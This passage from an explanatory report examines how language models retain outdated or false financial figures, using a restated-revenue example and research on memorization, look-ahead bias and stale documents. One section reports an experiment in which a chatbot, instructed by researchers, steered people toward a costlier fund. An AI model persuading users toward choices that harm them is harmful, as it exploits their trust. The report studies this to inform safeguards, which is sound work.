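The ranking question needs a different calculation, because a model that knows nothing about either company will be wrong about half the time. The repaired model's error rate therefore has to be compared with the control's. With 300 answers from each model and error rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points, so a small remaining effect would not show up.

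Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If the true rate of false answers is steady at 0.5%, a run of 300 questions has a 78% chance of containing at least one, so a single failure after a clean run is weak evidence that an update made things worse. Five failures would be much stronger evidence. If nothing had changed, each failure was equally likely to occur in either run, and the chance of all five falling in the second is about 3%.

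## Financial figures and events that models remember

Finance researchers measure what models remember because it can make backtests misleading. A backtest applies an investment strategy to past data to see how it would have performed. If a language model makes the forecasts and its training data covers the same period, a good result may only show that the model had learned what happened. Researchers call this error look-ahead bias.

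Nearly all of this work concerns true facts that a model should ignore during a test, such as the level of a share index on a day in 2015. It is good evidence of how precisely models remember financial figures and how hard it is to stop them from using one. It is much weaker evidence of how long a false figure lasts, because a false figure, unlike a true one, is contradicted by its correction.

### Recall of prices and statistics

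In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on every trading day from 1990 to February 2025. The model's training data ended in October 2023. One version of the question gave only the date, and another also gave the closing levels of the previous two days.

| Information in the question | Average error, before the cutoff | Average error, after the cutoff | Right direction, before | Right direction, after |
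|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 0.61% | 16.87% | 81% | 46% |
| Date and previous two levels | 0.50% | 0.64% | 81% | 54% |

When the model was given only the date, its error after the cutoff was almost entirely underestimation, as one would expect if it kept guessing near the last levels it had learned while the market rose. When it was given the previous two levels, its error stayed small even after the cutoff, because yesterday's level is a good guess at today's. Predicting the direction of change is therefore the better test of memory, and after the cutoff the model did little better than chance at it.

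Recall was more accurate for more prominent companies. For month-end share prices from 2014 to September 2023, the average error was 3.2% among the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% among the smallest. A model might therefore have memorized figures for a mid-sized company such as Norvane fairly weakly, although an annual revenue figure probably appears on more pages than any one month-end price.

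The model's average error on share prices since 1990 was 36% for Apple but only 0.4% for Meta, whose shares have traded since 2012. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older prices are more diluted in the training data. Another reason may be that Apple has split its shares several times, while Meta never has. Apple's old prices therefore exist in two versions, one as first quoted and one adjusted for later splits. If so, the model sometimes gave one valid version when the researchers expected the other. Restated figures could cause the same confusion because they also exist in two versions.

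### Instructions and disguised names

The simplest remedy for look-ahead bias is to tell the model to ignore what happened later. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked it for US economic growth in each quarter from 2011 to 2023.

| Place of the instruction | Answers | Refusals | Average error, percentage points | Right side of 2.5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
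| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | 0.05 | 98% |
| User's question only | 18 | 32 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 0.59 | 69% |

The instruction had practically no effect when it appeared only in the system prompt. When it appeared in the user's question, the model mostly refused to answer, and its remaining answers were less accurate. The lower accuracy could mean that the model was forecasting as somebody in 2010 would have, or that it was imitating a forecaster who didn't know the answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that answers alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and that the same problem applies to a model fine-tuned to forget. Their proof formalizes a difficulty that unlearning researchers face when a model stops giving an answer.

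Another remedy, disguising the company, works only partly. The researchers removed names, numbers, places and dates from chief executives' opening statements on calls with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft statement, in 66% of statements from large companies and in 31% from small ones. It identified both the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the correct quarter from a passage about production delays, design centres and a large order.

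The model was much less able to identify a company from a single headline. It named the right company for 7.5% of disguised headlines about the largest tenth of companies. The paper's baseline is random guessing, which scores 1.4%, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%, so there is little sign that the model recognized the companies. Disguising a company might also keep a false figure out of an answer, because the model links the figure to the company's name, but only if the rest of the text doesn't identify the company.

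Only some tasks carry this risk. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what came later. That knowledge would not change a revenue figure copied from a 2007 report, but a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash may judge differently whether a 2007 article on housing was optimistic.

### A test for remembered outcomes

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a way to check whether memory is helping a model's forecasts. They ask the model whether a company's shares rose or fell on a certain day, giving only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the researchers read the probability of each:

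> recall score = P(up) + P(down)

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, ticker and the date, Llama 3.3 70B assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If the same model reads the loan headline and predicts a rise, it may be remembering the rise rather than inferring it from the headline.

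The second step tests whether forecasts based on headlines work better when the recall score is high. Leaving out the error term, the researchers fit

> next-day return = *a* × forecast + *b* × recall score + *c* × (forecast × recall score)

A positive *c* suggests that the forecasts draw on remembered outcomes. Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, a forecast one step more favourable, such as "good" instead of "neutral", was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. That difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third, when the recall score was one standard deviation higher. In a similar test on companies' investment spending, the increase was about 12%.

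For 2024, after the model's training cutoff, *c* was no longer statistically significant. Gao and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the recall score was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries for that year, leaving almost no variation to test. A positive *c* could also arise because heavily covered events are both easier to remember and more likely to move prices. A simpler and more convincing result is that, within the training period, the model's recall of "up" or "down" predicted returns even without a headline.

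The test shows whether the bias is present but not how large it is. The recall score also measures only confidence, so a model that had wrongly learned that Norvane's shares rose on the day of its restatement would score as highly as one that had learned the truth. The method could help find false claims that a model makes confidently, but somebody would have to check each answer against the record.

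### How much memory inflates trading results

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) measured the effect on simulated trading. Models chose each month among five large technology companies during two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024. Holding the shares throughout earned about 25% in each period. The table shows how many percentage points each strategy's return was above or below that.

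| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent losers, no model | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |

The training data of the first three models covered 2021. Pitinf-Large is a commercial "point-in-time" model, whose developer limits its knowledge to a chosen date, in this case January 2020. Both periods were therefore new to it, and its advantage held steady. The pattern fits look-ahead bias, but the rule in the last row, which has no memory, also did almost 11 points worse in the second period, so market conditions could explain part of the decline. Five companies and two periods are too few to separate the causes.

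A model forecasting in real time cannot remember the outcome, because it has not happened yet. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected real-time forecasts of US inflation from ChatGPT and found them largely inaccurate and stale, although forecasts simulated for past dates had matched standard benchmarks.

Filtering out remembered forecasts has proved difficult. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, March 2026) combined seven models with different training cutoffs and tried to drop the forecasts that relied on memory. It looked for them using membership inference tests, which estimate from token probabilities whether a text was in a model's training data. The paper reported a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 4.11 and an improvement of 49%.

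They have since withdrawn both figures. They had charged trading costs to rival strategies but not to their own. They had also treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days, which inflated the ratios by a factor of about 4.5. In 56.7% of cases, the score had reached its maximum for so many models that the filter removed nothing. After they corrected the costs and dates, the original filter had a Sharpe ratio of 0.19, compared with 0.22 without a filter. A repaired filter reached 0.37, and leaving out the weakest model reached 0.38.

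The deeper problem was that the tests' apparent success at identifying which models had trained on a given date came mostly from differences between the models. Once Roy and colleagues put the scores on a common scale, accuracy fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A developer should therefore be wary of using membership inference to judge whether a model trained on particular pages about Norvane.

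The size of look-ahead bias also remains uncertain. Roy and colleagues cite a study by He and co-workers that compared models trained only on text from before each date with a much larger ordinary model. Trading on news with either kind of model produced similar risk-adjusted returns, so the bias was modest in that setting.

### Weakening a memory while the model answers

FINCAD leaves a model's weights alone and changes how it chooses each token. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, run the same model twice. One run receives the financial data for a trading decision, while the other receives only the company, the date and a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers. The method then combines the scores that the two runs give to each possible token:

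> adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory

These scores are logarithmic, so a token that scores 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Suppose "buy" scores 1 higher than "sell" with the data and 3 higher from memory. With α at 0.5, the adjusted difference is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, so the two are equally likely. FINCAD raises α when the model is more confident than usual about a company's direction on that date, and sets α to zero when the model is less confident than usual.

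In a simulation covering 2010 to 2020, Qwen2.5-14B traded five famous shares separately, starting with $100,000 each time. FINCAD cut the final values by 45% on average, with the largest cut for Nvidia, from $1,089,000 to $237,000. It cut Phi-4's final values by 19% on average. In 2025, after both models' training cutoffs, FINCAD left Phi-4's results unchanged for all five shares and Qwen's for three.

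FINCAD lowered the return, but it may have removed some sound judgement along with the memory, since holding Nvidia throughout would have produced $1,379,000. There is no version of the model without the memories to test this against. Li and colleagues also ranked 11 models by past performance and by performance in 2025. FINCAD raised the average correlation between the two rankings from 0.779 to 0.846, while disguising names lowered it to 0.547 and a stronger instruction to 0.482. These results come from one run per setting on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and the researchers say that FINCAD removes only part of the bias.

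Context-aware decoding, which FINCAD adapts, is closer to what the Norvane developer needs. It was designed to stop a model's memory from overriding a document in the prompt. If the prompt contained the restated accounts, subtracting the memory would make the model more likely to answer $3.1 billion.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose a cheaper alternative to retraining. The researchers, at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, fine-tune one small model on information to forget and another on information to retain, and use the difference between them to steer a large model:

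> adjusted probability ∝ large model's probability × (retain model's probability / forget model's probability)^α

Nobody has tried this on a restated figure, so this example uses made-up numbers to illustrate how it could work. Suppose α is 1, the forget model was trained on pages with Norvane's old revenue, and the retain model was trained on pages with the new revenue.

| Revenue | Large model | Forget model | Retain model | Adjusted |
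|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.2 billion | 90% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| $3.1 billion | 5% | 10% | 80% | 71% |
| Any other figure | 5% | 10% | 10% | 9% |

In the main financial test, researchers used two versions of a model with 4 billion weights to steer a model with 27 billion. They chose 41 company takeovers that the large model remembered and the small one mostly did not. They asked the large model what the buyer might acquire, as though it were the end of the year before the takeover. With steering, the large model named the real target significantly less often. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 77.9 to 77.6, although a cruder version of the steering that banned certain tokens lowered it to 75.1.

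A second test dealt with outdated impressions, which are closer to false claims than takeovers are. The forget model trained on reports of two airlines' performance in 2014–16, and the retain model trained on reports from 2022–24. Steering reduced the large model's tendency to choose an airline based on its older reputation, but the test covered only two companies in one industry.

Two such small models add about 30% to the computation for each token. The method can fail when their answer format differs from the large model's, because the adjustment then becomes noise. The method doesn't change the large model's weights, so anyone who runs that model without the small ones gets the old behaviour back.

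### First figures and revised ones

The nearest evidence on superseded figures comes from official statistics. The US government publishes a first estimate of economic growth for each quarter and revises it later. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for the revised figures and averaged ten answers per quarter. For 1980 to 2019, the best-fitting weighted average of the two published figures was

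> model's answer ≈ 0.41 × first estimate + 0.59 × revised figure

When they asked for the first estimate instead, the weights were 0.66 and 0.34. The model mixed the two versions no matter which one the question specified. Crane and colleagues point out that training text often lacks a clear date, so a model may not learn which version a passage refers to.

The first set of weights would give Norvane revenue of about $3.55 billion, a figure that never appeared on any page. But the weights describe averages over many quarters and repeated answers. A model that sometimes answered $4.2 billion and sometimes $3.1 billion could produce the same average, and for a company's accounts that seems more likely than a blended figure.

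For the 2010s, the model recalled first estimates of growth more accurately than revised figures, with typical errors of 0.55 and 1.07 percentage points respectively. The researchers suggest this may be because the press covers first releases far more than revisions. A quiet restatement of a company's accounts could also get little coverage, although one that followed a fraud would attract more attention. The comparison is limited because a first estimate is an honest approximation and most revisions are small.

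No published study appears to have measured whether models retain restated company accounts, withdrawn market news or corrected company facts.

### The false tariff report of 7 April 2025

Such a study would have to handle cases like the tariff report of 7 April 2025. That morning, with share prices falling over new US tariffs, a report spread that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. It attributed this to Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, who had answered a question about a pause on Fox News that morning but had not said this. The business channel CNBC showed the claim on screen, Reuters published it citing CNBC, and share prices jumped. The White House called it "fake news" within the hour, prices fell back, and Reuters withdrew its story.

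Two days later, Trump announced a real 90-day pause on the higher tariffs for most countries, but not China. A model that dates the pause to 7 April may have learned the false report, or it may have learned the true event but recalled the wrong date.

The balance between false and corrective text also differs from Norvane's. The false version went undenied for less than an hour, while articles about the mistake appeared for days. Most pages that mention the report probably call it false. Churina and colleagues found that models seldom adopted a false answer when only a small share of passages gave it, which suggests that a model would usually learn this story correctly. Copies of the original headline and social media posts could still have some effect.

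Kodak's loan would be a harder case. The US agency put it on hold ten days after the announcement, and many articles about the jump in Kodak's shares came out before then. A model could therefore remember the loan and the price rise without having learned that Kodak never received the money. Gao and colleagues' recall test would not detect this, because the shares really did rise.

### An experiment on withdrawn financial claims

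A first experiment could use 400 real restatements that each changed a company's reported revenue by at least 5%, half issued well before a model's training cutoff and half after it. In the second group, the model could have learned only the original figure. With search off, researchers would ask the model for each company's revenue "after any restatement", because the original figure correctly states what the company first reported. They would then compare the probabilities the model gives the original and restated figures, as Churina and colleagues did with true and false answers.

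If the original figure was more likely for 90% of companies in the second group and 40% in the first, corrections in the training data would probably explain much of the difference. With 200 companies in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be at most about ten percentage points. The companies in the two groups would need to be similar in size, press coverage and the age of their accounts, since Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that recall varies with prominence and date. With an Olmo model, the researchers could also count the training pages that contain each figure.

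Testing whether a model remembers withdrawn news requires questions about events, such as "Why did US shares jump shortly after 10 a.m. on 7 April 2025?" Graders would separate answers that describe a false report, answers that say a tariff pause was under consideration, and answers that confuse the report with the announcement on 9 April. Adding questions about false reports that never came true would help distinguish a retained claim from a mistaken date. Testing a model whose training data ended before April 2025 would show how often the wording of the question alone produces a wrong answer.

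Real cases cannot fully establish cause, because companies and news stories differ in too many ways. A second experiment would therefore add invented reports and their withdrawals during continual pretraining. Researchers could vary the number of pages carrying each version, the order in which the model trains on them, and whether the correction repeats the original claim. The baseline would be a copy of the model trained on the same ordinary text without the invented reports. Researchers would then train the model further on unrelated financial news and test whether a withdrawn claim fades, or returns once the model stops training on its correction.

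## Deciding whether to rely on a financial answer

Without measurements of how often models give outdated company figures, an analyst cannot look up the risk for a particular answer. But the analyst can reduce it by taking every figure that matters from a document instead of the model's weights. The procedure is much the same for a lender, a financial adviser or a private investor:

1. Decide what a wrong figure would cost.
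2. For each figure that could change the decision, find a dated primary source, such as the company's annual report, and check whether the company has corrected it since.
3. Give the model that document, with a note on which figures still apply, before asking any questions.
4. Check the figures in the answer against the document.
5. Have the person who will answer for the decision look at the sources as well as the answer.

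### How much checking a figure deserves

| Use | What a wrong figure does | Check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about an industry | Leaves a wrong impression | None, if nobody reuses the figure |
| Choosing companies to study further | Drops a good candidate or keeps a bad one | Compare a sample of figures with filings |
| Valuation, loan or advice to a client | Loses money, possibly somebody else's | Find a primary source for every material figure |
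| Trades or credit limits that software sets automatically | Loses money before anyone has read the answer | Take figures from a data feed and block any without a source |

Figures noted for one use in this table tend to be reused for others further down. For example, an analyst notes Norvane's revenue while reading about the freight industry, and a colleague copies it into a credit memo six months later. Marking unchecked figures in the notes takes almost no effort and prevents this.

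A figure is material if a plausible error in it would change the decision. Suppose a bank lends only to companies whose debt is at most 35% of revenue. Norvane has debt of $1.24 billion, so it needs revenue of at least

> $1.24 billion / 0.35 ≈ $3.54 billion

The false revenue figure of $4.2 billion passes the lender's test and the restated $3.1 billion fails it, so the lender has to check revenue. The number of trucks Norvane owns could be wrong by half without changing the result. For a private investor, only four or five figures may matter, such as revenue, profit, debt and the fees on a fund.

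### Finding the figure that still applies

Norvane's original annual report is a genuine, dated, official document that gives revenue of $4.2 billion. An analyst who checks the model's answer against it will find that the two agree.

Errors in legislation also persist in training data after they are corrected. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a dataset used to train legal models for passages that the EU had corrected in its own laws. The dataset still had the uncorrected wording for 95.5% of the 2,082 corrections that the search could test. The French version of one directive, for example, required employers to keep records for "at least one year" when the correct period was two. Five models then answered 59 questions about corrected passages from memory. When they committed to one version, it was the uncorrected one 45% of the time. With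 so few questions, the true rate could be from 31% to 60%, and Gracia could not show that the errors came from this dataset.

An analyst has to look for later corrections as well as the original accounts. In the US, a listed company that concludes investors should no longer rely on its published accounts has to say so in a Form 8-K, under Item 4.02. Anyone can read these notices, and any amended annual reports, in the Securities and Exchange Commission's free database. Checking a company's recent filings takes a few minutes and does not involve a model. For a private company, a lender can ask the borrower for the latest audited accounts and any changes to earlier ones.

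Software can help check financial answers. *FinGround* (2026) describes one such program. When two filings give different figures, it uses the more recent filing and flags the conflict. The flag is at least as useful as the preference for recent filings, because a newer document can repeat an old figure.

### How often models follow a document

Recent models nearly always follow a document that contradicts what they learned, if it states the fact plainly. The best financial evidence is *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (Du and Tang, 2025), which tested six models on 99 questions about US company filings. Du and Tang replaced the real figures in short extracts with invented ones and recalculated the right answers. A harder version also included the real figures as distractors, presented as belonging to another period, unit or part of the business. The models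 gave the answer that followed from the altered extract 99.7% of the time without the distractors and 99.5% with them.

That is reassuring, but the extracts contained little besides the figures the model needed. Without a document, the same models declined to answer any of the questions, so the test does not show how firmly they had learned the real figures. A false figure that a model gives in 17 of 20 answers, as in the earlier Norvane example, might be harder to override.

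*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested a stronger conflict, using general facts such as who directed a film. It paired each of 450 questions with a sentence giving a false answer. The table shows how often two models adopted that answer. The last two rows come from a test with 100 questions.

| What the model received | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
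| The false sentence and the question together | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| The false sentence after the model had already answered | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| The same, for the best-known third of subjects | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| An instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% |
| An instruction to use its own knowledge | 6.1% | 7.6% |

If an analyst asks a model for Norvane's revenue, gets $4.2 billion and then pastes in the restated accounts, the model is more likely to stick to the old figure than if it had seen the accounts first. It is safer to open a new chat, supply the accounts before asking the question and tell the model to use nothing else.

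A model can also follow a document and still reason less well with it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones and asked nine models the same questions about both versions. Every model was less accurate on the invented version, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. But only 1% to 3% of the wrong answers to questions that needed reasoning repeated the real fact. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share rose further. The partly altered documents are closer to Norvane's restated accounts, in which the company is familiar and the figure is new. The analyst therefore has to redo the calculation as well as look for the old figure.

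### When the document is out of date

Models readily follow the documents they are given, which can lead to wrong answers when a document is out of date. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official source had changed its position. They gave models the old document along with questions the models had answered correctly without it. With the document, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. Telling the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

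Telling a model to use only the supplied document protects against a false figure in its weights but increases the damage if that document is an outdated filing. This instruction is worth giving only after someone has checked which filing applies.

Telling a model when old advice stopped applying helps much more than telling it the date of the question. Ahmed and colleagues tested models on 50 cases in which they knew when the old advice had stopped applying. Changing only the date of the question had little effect on the models' answers. When the prompt stated the end date of the old advice, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

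Gracia found something similar by showing five models the original and corrected wording of a law side by side. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger ones mostly picked whichever came second. With a date on each version and a label on the correction, those four chose correctly at least 99% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time. The label made the test easy by practically giving the answer, but an analyst can do the same by adding a line to the top of Norvane's old report: "The revenue in this report no longer applies. The company restated it in September."

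Products that search for documents themselves add another source of error. Du and Tang asked their six models 432 questions about filings and required both the right number and citations that supported it. The models scored 99.5% when the prompt contained exactly the facts they needed, but 47.2% when an ordinary keyword search chose the passages. The search missed some of the necessary facts in about 18% of cases, and the models declined to answer in another 22%. A search that kept table rows intact raised the score to 58.8%.

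Commercial products may well search better than this, but a lender who pastes in Norvane's income statement avoids the problem altogether. Supplying the figures as tagged data, which US companies attach to their filings for software to read, also worked well, at 94.2% for a complete set. But the tags in Norvane's original report would still show $4.2 billion.

### Checking that the answer came from the filing

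The simplest check is to ask for the exact sentence or table row behind each figure and search for it in the filing. *Show Your Work* (2026) automates this check on 90 filings from 45 large US companies. Each answer has to include a word-for-word quotation, and software compares the number with the filing's tagged data. A genuine quotation can still contain the wrong figure, because an amended report often prints the old and new figures in neighbouring columns, and a model could quote the column headed "as previously reported".

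A second check borrows Du and Tang's method. The analyst makes a copy of the filing, changes revenue everywhere from $3.1 billion to a figure that nobody has published, such as $3.37 billion, and asks for the operating margin. With operating profit of $210 million, the results would mean:

| Model's answer | Probable source of the revenue figure |
|---|---|
| 6.2% | The altered filing |
| 5.0% | The old $4.2 billion in the weights |
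| 6.8% | The restated $3.1 billion, from the weights or a mention the analyst failed to change |

The analyst can also delete the revenue figure from the copy. The correct answer is then that revenue is missing from the filing. A model that still supplies $4.2 billion is filling the gap from its weights, and will probably do the same with other missing figures. Both tests check how the product works rather than a single answer, so running them on a few companies after each update should be enough. The analyst should delete the altered copies afterwards so that nobody mistakes one for the real accounts.

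### Why two models can agree on an error

Asking a second model is a popular check because it is cheap. It finds errors that one model makes and the other does not. To see what it misses, suppose each model's answer is the true figure, plus an error that both models share, plus an error of its own. Subtracting one answer from the other removes the truth and the shared error together:

> answer A − answer B = A's own error − B's own error

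If both models learned that Norvane's revenue was $4.2 billion, the difference is zero and the check reports success.

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, measured the errors that models share when reading financial reports. Four models read the same selected passages from 15,600 US annual reports and recorded whether each report stated a numerical covenant threshold. A covenant is a condition in a loan agreement, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two stronger models then read a sample of the reports in full. When all four models had found a threshold, the stronger models confirmed it in 138 of 140 reports. When all four had found none, an estimated 5% of reports contained one. About one in eight of the reports with a threshold were missed by all four models.

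The models could have made all of these shared misses without having learned the same false claim. Gun traced all 16 in the main sample to the way the system handled the text. In five, the software had not selected the passage with the threshold. In eight, the prompt had not covered that kind of clause. In two, the threshold was a formula, which the system did not treat as a number. In the last, all four models had found the threshold, but the software could not match their quotations to the text because the sentence ran across a page break.

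Gun also asked twelve other models a broader question about covenants in 500 documents. Two models were wrong on the same document about 5.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Difficult documents and mistakes in the reference answers could each explain some of this, although correcting seven such mistakes barely changed the ratio.

This suggests that checking an answer against a different source is better than asking a different model. A second model from another developer may have trained on the same 1,000 pages about Norvane, while a person with the amended annual report does not depend on those pages.

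### What to ask a vendor

Many lenders and advisers use a language model built into a product they buy from another company. A vendor's statement that it has deleted false data does not cover models already trained on that data. A promise not to train on the customer's own data is even less relevant, since Norvane's false figure came from public web pages.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Reply that would not |
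|---|---|---|
| Which of your models trained on the false documents before you deleted them? | Training dates for each model in use, and a list of those you retrained | "We have removed the data" |
| Does the model still give the false figure? | Counts from varied questions with search off, beside results from a control model | One correct answer |
| Did you test the version we will use? | Results for that exact version, and notice before it changes | Results for an earlier version |
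| Which filing does the search return when a company has restated its accounts? | A trial on restated companies that the buyer chooses, showing the date of each document | "We use live data" |
| How accurate is the product on whole filings? | A score from tests in which the product had to find the passage | A score from tests that supplied the passage |
| How do you check answers? | The source that the check uses, and how often model and checker are wrong together | The rate at which two models agree |
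| Does anyone benefit from the recommendations? | The assistant's instructions and the vendor's commission agreements | A disclosure on the screen |

A vendor that builds on another company's model may reasonably say it can't answer the first question. The buyer should then assume that the weights could contain the false figure and rely on documents for everything material. The trial on restated companies is probably the most useful item here because the buyer can run it without the vendor's help. Ten companies would be enough to reveal a search that usually returns the old report.

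### How readily people follow a chatbot

An adviser might hope that clients would notice a bad recommendation. An experiment at the University of Bayreuth suggests that many would not. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had online participants choose between two funds that tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees. One took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%. For someone paying in *x* units each period, the final value is proportional to

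> (*x* − fee per payment) × (1 − final fee)

With payments of 40 units, the first fund comes to 34.6 and the second to 33.0. With payments of 100 units, the first comes to 89.2 and the second to 91.2. One fund was better for a given payment whatever the index did, and a participant could work out which with a calculator.

Some participants got advice from a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote a randomly chosen fund. Others got advice from a person who earned a commission if the participant chose a particular fund. The table shows the share of participants who chose the better fund.

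| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the participant's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The chatbot raised that share by more than 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30, depending on which fund it promoted. In the bank version, participants knew that another participant, who played the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice, but this made no measurable difference.

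The experiment is evidence about people, not evidence that models contain false claims. The same model was right in 99% of trials when the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better, so its bad advice came from its instructions. Participants also earned only £4.46 on average, and people might take more care with their savings. But a client who follows a chatbot's advice to choose the more expensive of two funds is unlikely to catch an outdated revenue figure, which is harder to check than a fee.

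Many investors could make this mistake. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 836 UK retail investors by the polling company Opinium, in which 54% had used AI for information about investments and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

### What supervisors expect

In 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on model risk, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new guidance on 17 April, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC's bulletin (2026) describes the approach as risk-based.

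According to the OCC's announcement, the guidance should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it discusses how to validate vendors' products. But it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so it covers a bank's traditional credit-scoring model but not a language model that writes the credit summary on Norvane.

Examiners may still ask about that language model. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. It covers uses such as credit decisions and customer service, and has parts on human control, vendors, testing and documentation. Newsroom America reports that the framework is a resource for examiners and sets no new expectations for banks. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook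 for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published similar material in September, with questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. A bank that keeps the results of its quotation checks and altered-filing tests can show them to examiners.

UK and EU authorities have focused more on responsibility. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing model risk took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital, and also cover models bought from vendors. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whatever tools they use. The European Securities and Markets Authority told investment firms in May 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The EU's AI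 Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, but that category does not include systems used in lending to companies such as Norvane.

An adviser who passes on a false figure cannot expect to shift the blame to the model. A private investor who asks a general chatbot has less protection, since there may be no regulated adviser.

### Four hundred figures and one shared error

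The lender's file on Norvane and its competitors contains 400 figures that a model extracted or calculated. If 2% are wrong, there are eight errors. A check that catches 90% of errors should leave

> 400 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.8 errors

Eight errors may be acceptable in a file of that size, depending on what they are. They could be unrelated slips, such as misread digits, or they could be Norvane's false revenue and seven results that depend on it, including the company's profit margin, ranking and debt as a share of revenue.

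| Eight errors | Expected errors left | Chance that any are left |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated slips, which the check catches independently | 0.8 | 57% |
| One false figure and its results, which the check catches or misses together | 0.8 | 10%, in which case all eight remain |
| One false figure and its results, which the checking model has also learned | Close to 8 | Close to 100% |

The first two rows have the same average, but in the second the remaining errors are all in the same direction and reinforce one another. The margin, the ranking and the debt ratio look consistent because they share one wrong input. In the third row the 90% rate no longer applies, because it was measured on ordinary mistakes, which don't include a wrong figure that both models learned from the same pages.

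Adding another checker helps less than it seems to, because checkers can miss the same errors. If there are eight errors and two checkers each miss 10% independently, both miss 1%, which leaves 0.08 errors on average. If they miss the same errors 5.5 times as often, the ratio Gun found for a different task, they leave 0.44. If both have learned the false revenue figure, they leave all eight.

The lender can do better by checking inputs instead of results. Suppose 25 of the 400 figures could change the decision. Comparing them with current filings takes about two hours, at five minutes each. The other 375 would still contain an average of 0.75 errors after the automatic check, if those errors are independent, but none would affect the loan. One of the 25 is Norvane's revenue, which the amended annual report gives as $3.1 billion. With that figure, the company's debt is 40% of its revenue,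 instead of the 30% calculated from the model's figures. The bank's limit is 35%, so the loan does not qualify.
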